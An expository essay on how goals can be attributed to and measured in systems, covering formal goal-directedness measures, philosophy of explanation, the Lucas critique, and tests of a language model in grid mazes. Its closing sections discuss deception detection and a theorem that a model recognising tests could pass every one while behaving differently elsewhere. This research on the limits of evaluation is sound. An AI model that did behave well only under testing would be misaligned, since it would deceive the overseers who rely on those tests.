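*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) showed that every system's behaviour is the best way of achieving some goal. Checking whether a system does what is best for some goal therefore can't tell us whether it has one. Other researchers have instead tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal predicts or explains what a system does. Their scores depend on which goals they consider and what they compare those goals with.

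### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor and colleagues describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together as a teleo-environment, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and returns what the system senses next. It also produces a signal, which the system doesn't see, that is either "success" or "nothing". The system's goal is to make success happen at least once, and its policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of doing so. The teleo-environment represents what the observer takes the system to believe, so it doesn't have to resemble the real environment.

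The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the system would do after any history.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this by constructing a suitable environment for any deterministic policy, meaning one with no randomness. The environment sends random sensor readings. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 if it has followed the policy exactly so far. After a single deviation, it can never succeed again.

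A system that follows the policy goes n steps without success with probability (1/4)ⁿ, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy might deviate before the first success. For example, a clock that alternates between tick and tock is uniquely optimal in an environment where one wrong sound permanently rules out success. A clock that makes its first mistake at the third sound fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64.

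Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, the clock could do anything afterwards and still be optimal. The sensor readings are random for a similar reason, since a system could respond in any way to a reading that never occurs and still be optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann fit degenerate pairs to any policy by adjusting the planner. Here the observer keeps the planner perfectly rational and adjusts the system's beliefs and goal instead.

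### Chance and memory

A stochastic policy, which chooses actions partly at random, is never uniquely optimal. Suppose an agent stays with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. If staying leads to success with probability a and going with probability b, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8a + 0.2b. This can't exceed the larger of a and b, so always taking the better action is at least as good. A stochastic policy can therefore be optimal only if it ties with others, as when the agent's actions make no difference to success. This argument doesn't apply to an entropy-regularised agent, which gets a bonus for randomness itself.

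Limited memory changes this result. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. He has to leave at the second exit, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at every exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is uniquely optimal for a driver without memory, and gives him a one in four chance. Always continuing and always turning off both fail. A driver with a memory could succeed every time by counting the exits.

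We might also require the beliefs we attribute to a system to change sensibly over time. Without limits on memory, this requirement excludes nothing either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that success hasn't happened yet.

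Suppose a system gains nothing from a second success, and its first move succeeds with probability 0.9. If that move succeeds, action A would bring a second success. If it fails, only action B can still bring the first. The system can't tell which has happened, but it should choose B, because only B can bring a success that matters. It therefore acts as if it were certain that the first move had failed. We can avoid this odd belief by attributing a different environment to the system, in which success can happen only once. For the absent-minded driver, however, the attributed beliefs can't update in this way.

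McGregor and colleagues call their main result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", but they note that its chief limitation is that their framework shows which beliefs and goals are consistent with a system's behaviour without ranking them. They suspect that it is rarely, if ever, useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. The proposals that follow do rank explanations.

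### Is it an agent or a device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device follows rules that link its inputs to its outputs, while an agent tries to achieve a goal. They treat the two as equally likely at first, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents they consider, and D is its average probability over all the devices.

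In their tests, a triangle moves through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. If exactly one of the four actions is best at every step, and the agent takes it m times in T steps, the behaviour has probability

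(1/3)ᵀ⁻ᵐ × m!(T − m)! / (T + 1)!

for that goal. A is the average of these probabilities over the four balloons.

A device reacts only to its context, which consists of what is in front of it and its own last action. It has a fixed probability for each action in each context, and the calculation averages over all such probabilities. If the device is in one context n times and takes the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that context contributes a factor of

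3! n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

to D.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along an empty corridor, always in the same direction and in the same context, and each step is the only best move towards the red balloon. If the red balloon is the goal, the steps have probability 1/11. If the other three balloons lie in the opposite direction, they add almost nothing, so A is about 1/44, or 0.023. D is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87 per cent.

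This probability depends on the prior and on how many goals we consider. If there were 400 possible goals, and the other 399 fitted as badly, A would be a hundred times smaller and the probability would fall to 6 per cent. With four goals but a prior probability of one in ten that the triangle is an agent, the probability would be 42 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six paths. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

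| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

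These results mostly match what we would expect. An inefficient route can still be good evidence of a goal if the goal is hard to reach by following simple rules. The exception is the random path, which the method gives a 92 per cent probability of having come from a device. That figure only compares the two mixtures, and both explain the path poorly. Choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either.

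The path with two balloons shows how much the verdict can depend on the kinds of agent we allow. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, an agent was more probable than a device by a factor of about 700 trillion. With an agent that had to keep one goal throughout, the agent's score was 92.1, and the device was more probable by a factor of about a trillion.

Orseau and colleagues also considered much larger sets of devices, which could include every computer program, weighted by a simplicity prior. But some of these programs plan towards goals, so any agent is also a device. Describing it as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch it, so the evidence that it is an agent can never exceed a fixed limit. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, because planning takes time. However, if the penalty does not apply to agents'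 planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal's description twice, which is a choice about the prior that no behaviour could test.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random choice. They start with a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, they find the policy with the highest causal entropy. In a Markov decision process, these are the policies of entropy-regularised agents with different values of β, from minus infinity to infinity. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

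MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ].

Here k is the number of possible actions, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and the expectation is over its actual behaviour. The score is zero if the goal predicts no better than chance. With one decision, the score is at most log k.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the score is

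0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, ln 2 (about 0.69), because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be accidental than consistently finding it, but they suggest a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases.

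Letting β vary also makes the units of utility irrelevant, because halving β cancels the effect of doubling every utility.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can calculate the score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. The choice of set then matters a great deal. For an agent that moves between Home and Office for a long time, the formula gives these scores per move:

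| Behaviour | Utility depends only on the place | Utility depends on the place and the action |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays at Home, always leaves the Office | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Stays at Home with probability 0.8, leaves the Office with probability 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Always moves to the other place | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always moves between two places spends half its time in each, so no preference for one over the other predicts its moves better than chance. A preference for moving, however, predicts them perfectly. The same behaviour therefore gets either the lowest possible score or the highest, depending on which kind of goal is considered.

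The last column measures only how far the agent's choices are from random. It doesn't measure goals, because Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that for any policy, some reward for places and actions reproduces it exactly. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem for deterministic policies. They avoid it by choosing outcomes that exclude the agent's own actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative for the same reason.

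### Easy goals and intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. They calculated one score using the true reward. For the other, they used a small neural network to search for the best utility function over squares.

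In the first experiment, an optimal agent was made to act at random increasingly often, and both scores fell towards zero. In the second, the agent was always optimal, but the goal grew from one square to as many as four on each side of the corner. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The other score stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

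The same pattern appears in a simpler case, where a mouse chooses between ten doors and nine of them lead to cheese. If the mouse always takes the nearest of the nine, it scores only ln(10/9), about 0.11, for wanting cheese, but ln 10, about 2.30, for wanting to go through that particular door. The narrower goal scores higher even if the mouse cares only about cheese.

An intermediate step can also look like the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through certain earlier events, its goal-directedness score for those events is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Suppose a commuter gets paid whenever she reaches the Office, and her choices affect her pay in no other way. She is then at least as goal-directed towards reaching the Office as towards being paid. This makes it easier to detect that an agent has some goal, because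 the observer doesn't have to wait for the final result, but it doesn't help the observer identify the goal.

The measure also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions lead them to spend their time in different places. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

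### Shimi's sufficient statistics

Adam Shimi's proposal gives every possible goal several scores instead of one. A goal specifies which states the system should reach in each of a finite set of environments, and the observer knows what the system would do in all of them. The goal must have a shorter description than the system's policy. This excludes goals defined as whatever states the policy reaches, but it also leaves very simple systems with few possible goals.

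Each goal gets four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Complexity is 1 − 1/K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the goal.
- Generalisation is the share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, among those where it is possible, minus a correction for goals that a random policy would soon reach.
- Efficiency is the number of steps an optimal policy would need, divided by the number the system takes.
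- Explainability reflects how closely the system's actions match those of a policy trained to pursue the goal.

If a system reaches a goal from nine of ten starting states, and the correction is 0.05, its generalisation is 0.85. If it takes eight steps where six would do, its efficiency is 0.75. Another number, independent of the goal, measures how well a simple mechanical model predicts the system. Subtracting this number from a goal's explainability shows whether the goal or the mechanical model better explains the system.

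The result again depends on what the observer includes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that always runs to the corner. For this mouse, the goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get the same generalisation and efficiency unless the set of mazes includes some with the cheese outside the corner.

Shimi suggests that a goal is the system's main one if its generalisation is much higher than every other goal's, perhaps twice as high. But a mouse that reaches the corner also reaches the area around it. Reaching that area is a slightly broader goal that would usually have almost the same generalisation, so a goal should rarely meet this condition.

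Shimi calls these numbers sufficient statistics, meaning that they seem to be enough to answer any question about a system's goals, though he accepts that he has no proof of this. This differs from Fisher's sense of the term, because Shimi's proposal has no probability model of behaviour and therefore no parameter for the numbers to be sufficient for.

The formulas are also partly arbitrary. Explainability uses the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one, divided by the best action's value. If these values are 2 and 1, the result is 1/2. Adding 8 to both makes it 1/10, although this doesn't change which action is better or by how much. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't have this fault. Shimi ran no tests, and the formulas are generally impossible to calculate for real systems because they require complete knowledge of behaviour and the lengths of shortest programs.

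### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Two of their objections concern underspecified goals and coarse goals.

An underspecified goal leaves open what counts as achieving it. "Tidy the room" doesn't settle where the books should go, but a utility function has to give a value to every arrangement. Observers who fill in the details differently will get different scores. An observer could consider many versions of the goal and take the best, as MacDermott and colleagues do, or average over them, as Orseau and colleagues do. Taking the best favours versions that are too narrow, as with the mouse's favourite door. Averaging avoids rewarding a goal just because it has many versions, but it requires a prior over them.

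A coarse goal is one that many different behaviours achieve. The mouse with nine good doors could want nothing but cheese and still score only 0.11. MacDermott and colleagues reply to this kind of problem by treating their score as a measure of evidence, so a low score doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. An experimenter can also make the goal harder to achieve. If she moves the cheese behind a single door that the mouse has never preferred, and the mouse goes there every time, its score for wanting cheese rises to 2.30. This approach works well for mice and cheese, but the experimenter must guess the goal well enough to design the test.

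Orseau and colleagues would accept part of the conclusion, since they call their definition of agency relative and their probabilities subjective. But a relative measure need not be arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the goals, the rival explanations and the prior will calculate the same probability from the same behaviour. A sufficient statistic is also relative to a model, and statisticians still find it useful. The harder problem is choosing the goals and rival explanations, because the behaviour does not determine which ones the observers should agree on.

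Looking inside the system may narrow the choice. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows a machine's internal states and how they change. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't fully observe the state.) The observer assigns each internal state a belief, which doesn't have to be true. The interpretation is consistent if every input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief follows from the old one by Bayes' rule, and if the machine always acts optimally on its current belief.

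This test can rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour. A machine with only one internal state can't change state, so we can't consistently interpret it as learning from its inputs. But the test doesn't exclude trivial goals. If a machine always produces the same output, we can still consistently interpret producing that output as its only goal.

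## What does explanation by goals add to a statistical description?

An observer could try to predict what an agent will do next without mentioning goals, by recording how often it does each thing in each situation. To see what goals add, we need to know how much these frequencies can explain by themselves.

### Explaining with probabilities

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that we should have expected it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied that this standard allows irrelevant facts to count as explanations. Suppose a man takes his wife's birth control pills every day and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we should have expected this, but the pills don't explain it.

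Salmon's alternative, the statistical-relevance model, uses only factors that change the probability of the outcome. We divide the cases by every such factor, then merge groups in which the outcome is equally probable. To explain a particular case, we list the groups with their probabilities and state which group the case belongs to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes one of Salmon's examples. Patients with a streptococcal infection may or may not receive penicillin, and their strain may or may not resist it. Suppose treated patients with a non-resistant strain recover quickly with probability 0.9, and everyone else with probability 0.4, so the four combinations reduce to two groups. If a treated patient with a non-resistant strain recovers quickly, her group and the two probabilities explain why. Salmon accepted that the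 same facts would equally explain a slow recovery by someone else in her group.

For an agent in a Markov decision process, this procedure leads to its policy. The commuter, for example, stays at Home with probability 0.8 and at the Office with probability 0.4. Her probability of staying depends on where she is, so we divide her decisions by place. If nothing else changes these probabilities, we don't need to divide the decisions further.

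Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, state that Salmon's division is the minimal sufficient statistic, provided that any useful summary of the factors is sufficient. *Computational Mechanics* defines a minimal sufficient statistic as one that we can work out from every other sufficient statistic. Salmon's groups have this property because he puts cases with the same probability of the outcome in the same group. If a summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, two cases with the same summary have the same probability of that outcome, so the summary determines the group.

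Salmon's statistics predict an outcome and Fisher's help to estimate a parameter, but both discard details that make no further difference to the task. Salmon's complete explanation of the commuter's behaviour contains only the two probabilities that an observer could learn by watching her forever, so it doesn't determine whether she likes being at Home or dislikes the trip out.

### Why relevance doesn't determine causes

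The standard objection to Salmon's model is that different causes can produce the same probabilities. Suppose a woman expects rain on half of all days. On those days, she checks the forecast with probability 0.8 and takes an umbrella with probability 0.9. On other days, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that, once we know whether she expects rain, knowing whether she checked the forecast doesn't help us predict whether she takes the umbrella.

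Perhaps the forecast makes her expect rain, so she takes the umbrella. Or perhaps she sees clouds and expects rain, so she both checks the forecast and takes the umbrella. The probability of each combination of events is the same under both accounts. But if we took away her phone so that she couldn't check the forecast, she would take the umbrella on 26 per cent of days under the first account and still on 50 per cent under the second.

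Salmon used experiments to distinguish causes from effects. In one example, two actors eat a spoiled meal and fall ill, and the theatre cancels the performance. The cancellation is evidence that they are ill, but doesn't explain their illness. To show this, Salmon imagined the theatre using substitutes, or cancelling when nobody was ill. He also admitted that he would have serious misgivings about his model if a statistical analysis of causation failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave up trying to characterise explanation in purely statistical terms.

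### Wanting one thing and believing another

To explain an action by a goal is to claim that the agent did it because of what she wanted and believed. For example, a commuter walks to the station because she wants to be at work by nine and believes the train is the fastest way there. A statistician might record only that she walks to the station on 95 per cent of weekday mornings.

If a strike stops the trains for the first time, a statistician has no record of what a commuter does on such days. Someone who believes she wants to get to work can predict that she will take the bus, or perhaps ring a colleague with a car. That prediction could be wrong if she mostly enjoys trains, in which case she may stay at home. After a few strikes, the statistician could include strikes as a factor and predict just as well, so knowing the goal is most useful when conditions are new.

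A goal also gives us a standard for calling an action a mistake, while frequencies alone let us say only that one action is rarer than another. If the commuter walks to the station because she hasn't heard about the strike, her action makes sense given what she believes, but it doesn't get her to work. If she knows about the strike and walks there out of habit, her mistake is failing to act on what she knows.

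A goal gives us a standard for calling some of an agent's actions mistakes. This standard adds little to a statistical description if we assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and watch it in one environment, because its mistakes are then just its rarer actions. The standard matters more when the usual action is the mistake, as when someone pays every month for a gym she never visits. But we can call that a mistake only if we have an independent idea of what she wants.

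Explanations by goals and beliefs can also depend on how the agent thinks of a situation. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49. Both beliefs are true in exactly the same situations. But suppose a host wants a biscuit for each of her seven guests. If a friend tells her that there are seven in the jar, she will bring the jar to the table. If he tells her that the square of the number is 49, she may hesitate, or open another packet to be safe.

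McGregor and colleagues' own framework can't represent this difference, and neither can an ordinary reward function, which gives a situation the same number however anyone describes it. They suggest the difference matters for explaining an agent's delays and errors. A statistician could record that the friend's wording affects how quickly the host acts. An explanation by beliefs adds that this happens because she has to work out a square root.

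### What makes an explanation by goals true?

Donald Davidson argued in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action. Many philosophers had thought that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. Suppose the commuter has two reasons to go to the station: to get to work and to see a friend who sells coffee there. Either would make sense of her walk, but she might go only because of the first. Davidson argued that the best way to understand this "because" is that the first reason caused her to go.

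Davidson later accepted that a desire and a belief can cause what someone does without making it intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out exactly how a desire and a belief must cause an action for it to be intentional.

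Davidson also asked how an interpreter could understand a stranger whose language she doesn't know. If the stranger points at a ketch and calls it a "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently. The interpreter can't work out what he means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson called this problem radical interpretation. His answer, the principle of charity, was that she should assume most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent by her own standards. Davidson thought she has no choice, because unless the stranger is right about a great deal, nothing determines what his mistakes are about.

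David Lewis gave the interpreter more to work with in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". She starts with every physical fact about the stranger, whom Lewis called Karl, including facts about his body and history, and looks for beliefs and desires that meet several constraints. They should give Karl good reasons for what he does and be roughly what he ought to believe and want, given his evidence and upbringing. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share normative assumptions of this kind. Lewis's constraints count against Armstrong and Mindermann's "greedy" pair, in which the agent gets a reward for doing whatever it was going to do anyway, because no ordinary upbringing would give Karl that desire.

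Lewis believed that the right constraints would not allow two perfect but radically different interpretations, though he admitted that he held this on faith. If someone found two, he would conclude that we had missed a constraint. His constraints are also too loose to settle which ordinary explanation is right, such as whether Karl likes Home or dislikes the trip out, unless something else in Karl's history favours one.

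Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have and acts on them rationally. Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

Dennett's best argument for the intentional stance is that without it we would miss something real. Suppose Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics. They would know which keys he was about to press to order shares, but not that he could have placed the same order by telephone or in person. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett added that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every data point. For example, suppose an agent in a grid of 100 squares always takes a shortest path to one of them. A table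 giving one of four directions for each of the other 99 squares takes 198 bits. If we already have a map and a program that plans routes, naming the target square takes only seven bits.

Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no fact about which was right. Realists about goals find this hard to accept because they hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal and helps to produce its behaviour. Jerry Fodor, who defended an inner "language of thought", could easily explain the biscuit example by saying that the host has one mental sentence containing "seven" and another containing "49", and needs time to get from one to the other.

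In 1981, Ned Block gave another argument for looking inside a system. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like a person, but only by looking up answers that its programmers had thought of. If the machine doesn't understand what it says, behaviour alone can't determine whether a system has a mind. A common reply is that the table of answers would be far too large to build, so intelligent behaviour is still excellent evidence of a mind in practice.

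Looking inside an agent doesn't remove the need for interpretation. Biehl and Virgo point out that we can consistently interpret a machine as acting on its surroundings even if it has no outputs and so can't affect them. A realist therefore has to show that an internal state represents a goal, not just that we can describe it that way.

### Would the agent adapt?

The causal part of Davidson's account suggests an experiment. If an agent acts because of the result it expects, changing that result should change what the agent does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a proposed definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

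In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

so going right is the better choice. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, going left becomes better. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. In contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't grow when somebody widens the pipe.

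The method can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose the mouse gets cheese just as often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't make this distinction, since it always scores such an intermediate step at least as highly as the final goal.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as it did before, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment,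 but a policy that has stopped learning generally won't adapt.

The answer also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. The method also merges two agents that share a goal into one. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally after every change.

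We can't test the definition by watching without interfering. Suppose the ice and the cheese never change. One mouse goes right because it has learned where the cheese usually is, and another always turns right out of habit. Both produce the same record, however long we watch. They differ only in what they would do if the experimenters moved the cheese.

A record in which conditions happen to change can be misleading too. Perhaps cold nights make the ice more slippery and also make the mouse prefer the warmer left side. Its choices would then vary with the ice even if it wasn't responding to the ice. Kenton and colleagues therefore use experiments in which researchers control each variable, and leave passive data to future work.

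Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) apply similar reasoning in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned habit. A poker player who bluffs would act differently if she thought her opponent wouldn't believe her.

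How an agent adapts can also reveal its beliefs about causes. In simulations in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), changes in a doctor's treatments showed with high accuracy how two hidden diseases were causally related, even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment.

Passing such a test wouldn't satisfy a realist like Fodor, because a mouse with a stored rule for every combination of ice and cheese would adapt perfectly, like a small version of Block's machine. But the test does rule out the rock and the mouse that always turns right, which passive observation can't do.

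### The Lucas critique

Economists face this problem whenever a government asks what a new policy would do. They usually have records of how people behaved under the old one. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that models fitted to such records can forecast well in the short term and still provide no useful information about a change of policy. The models contain people's decision rules, such as how much they spend out of a given income. But those rules depend on what people expect, and a new policy changes what they should expect.

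His first example is consumption, based on work by Milton Friedman and John Muth. Suppose a consumer wants to spend her permanent income, the constant amount that is worth as much to her as the income she expects from now on. If she forecasts well from her past income, her spending in year t is

cₜ = (1 − γ)yₜ + γ(1 − w)(yₜ + wyₜ₋₁ + w²yₜ₋₂ + …),

apart from random variation. Here yₜ is her income, γ is her discount factor, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when more of the changes in her income are temporary. With γ = 0.95 and w = 0.9, she spends £14.50 of an extra £100 in the first year, because she can't tell whether the increase will last.

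An economist with enough data could estimate this rule very accurately. In Salmon's terms, her past incomes are the relevant factors, and the division is complete. Now suppose the government announces a payment of £100, and she believes the announcement:

| New policy | Extra spending in the first year, by the old rule | What she actually spends |
|---|---|---|
| A single payment | £14.50 | £5 |
| The same payment every year | £14.50 | £100 |

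The old rule predicts the same response to both policies, since it uses only the income she has received so far. Her goal hasn't changed, but she now knows how long the money will last. An economist who knew her goal and her beliefs could have predicted both responses.

Lucas accepted that the forecasters of his day were successful, but pointed out that they kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which is sensible if people's decision rules drift slowly. Forecasts made this way can have small errors over the next few months and unlimited errors in the long run, so a good forecasting record is not evidence that the same equations can predict the effects of a new policy.

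Many economists responded by building models from tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models are open to the same criticism. They assume that people correctly anticipate future prices, and if people don't, an economist may mistake a belief for a taste. For example, a family that expects the government to cancel the yearly £100 will save most of the money. An economist who assumes the family trusts the announcement will conclude that it is unusually thrifty, and will be surprised by how much it spends after a pay rise it expects to keep.

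## Can tests of a language model show what it is aiming at?

An observer has advantages with a language model that she doesn't have with a person. She can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and measure its internal activity. But the model may recognise a test, and many tests consist only of conversation, where it is hard to separate the model's goals from what someone asked it to say.

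### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They showed it a grid as text and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the model made ten runs on each of ten grids.

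The model moved correctly every time on open floors, but only two thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy. This is evidence against a habit such as always heading for one corner, which would have failed as soon as the goal moved.

In other grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

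### Judging moves by the model's own map

A model with the right goal may still make a wrong move if it misrepresents where things are. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before the model starts reasoning. The probe correctly predicted roughly 70 per cent of squares. Its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average, but it often missed walls.

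They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grids | Moves that were right on the true grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Densest mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |
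| Average over all sizes | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

More than half of the wrong moves would have been right if the grid had looked like the map decoded from the model. These moves are evidence that the model was pursuing the goal if they are judged by that map, but evidence that it wasn't if they are judged by the true grid.

However, the decoded map explains fewer of the model's moves overall than the true grid does. If the map matched the model's beliefs exactly, and the model planned well, it should explain more. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they kept only the most likely position for the goal and for the model. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid. But extra candidates also make a random move more likely to count as right. Even a single map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong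 moves look right by chance, because two of the four moves often shorten the route on an open floor.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe found. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once. Replacing it in one layer, at the points in the text where the probe worked, had no effect.

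The probe also gives evidence about the model's beliefs, not its goal. It was trained to find the square that the prompt labelled as the goal, and it might work just as well on a model that was trying to avoid that square. The researchers assumed that the model was trying to reach the square, then used its beliefs to explain its mistakes.

A second probe tested for plans by predicting the model's next move from its internal activity. It was correct 66 per cent of the time using activity from after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 42 per cent using activity from before reasoning and 25 per cent for guessing. The map became harder to decode over the same period, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent, so what a probe can decode depends on when the activity is recorded.

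### When a model recognises a test

The maze had no reason to make the model behave differently from usual. A safety test might, if the model can tell that it is a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what such tests can establish about a model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intended. The main theorem has three assumptions:

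- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on clues about whether the model is in a test.
- Two different hypotheses about the model's aims imply the same behaviour throughout the test, but different behaviour elsewhere.

The test can't distinguish these two hypotheses. Every reply in the test has the same probability under both, so every possible test result does too. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

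The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption, which already says that the two policies agree throughout the test. It doesn't need the second, but the second makes the third more plausible. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, however many there are. If a model can't recognise tests, a bad policy can pass only if it misbehaves solely in situations the evaluator happened to miss, so adding more tests will help.

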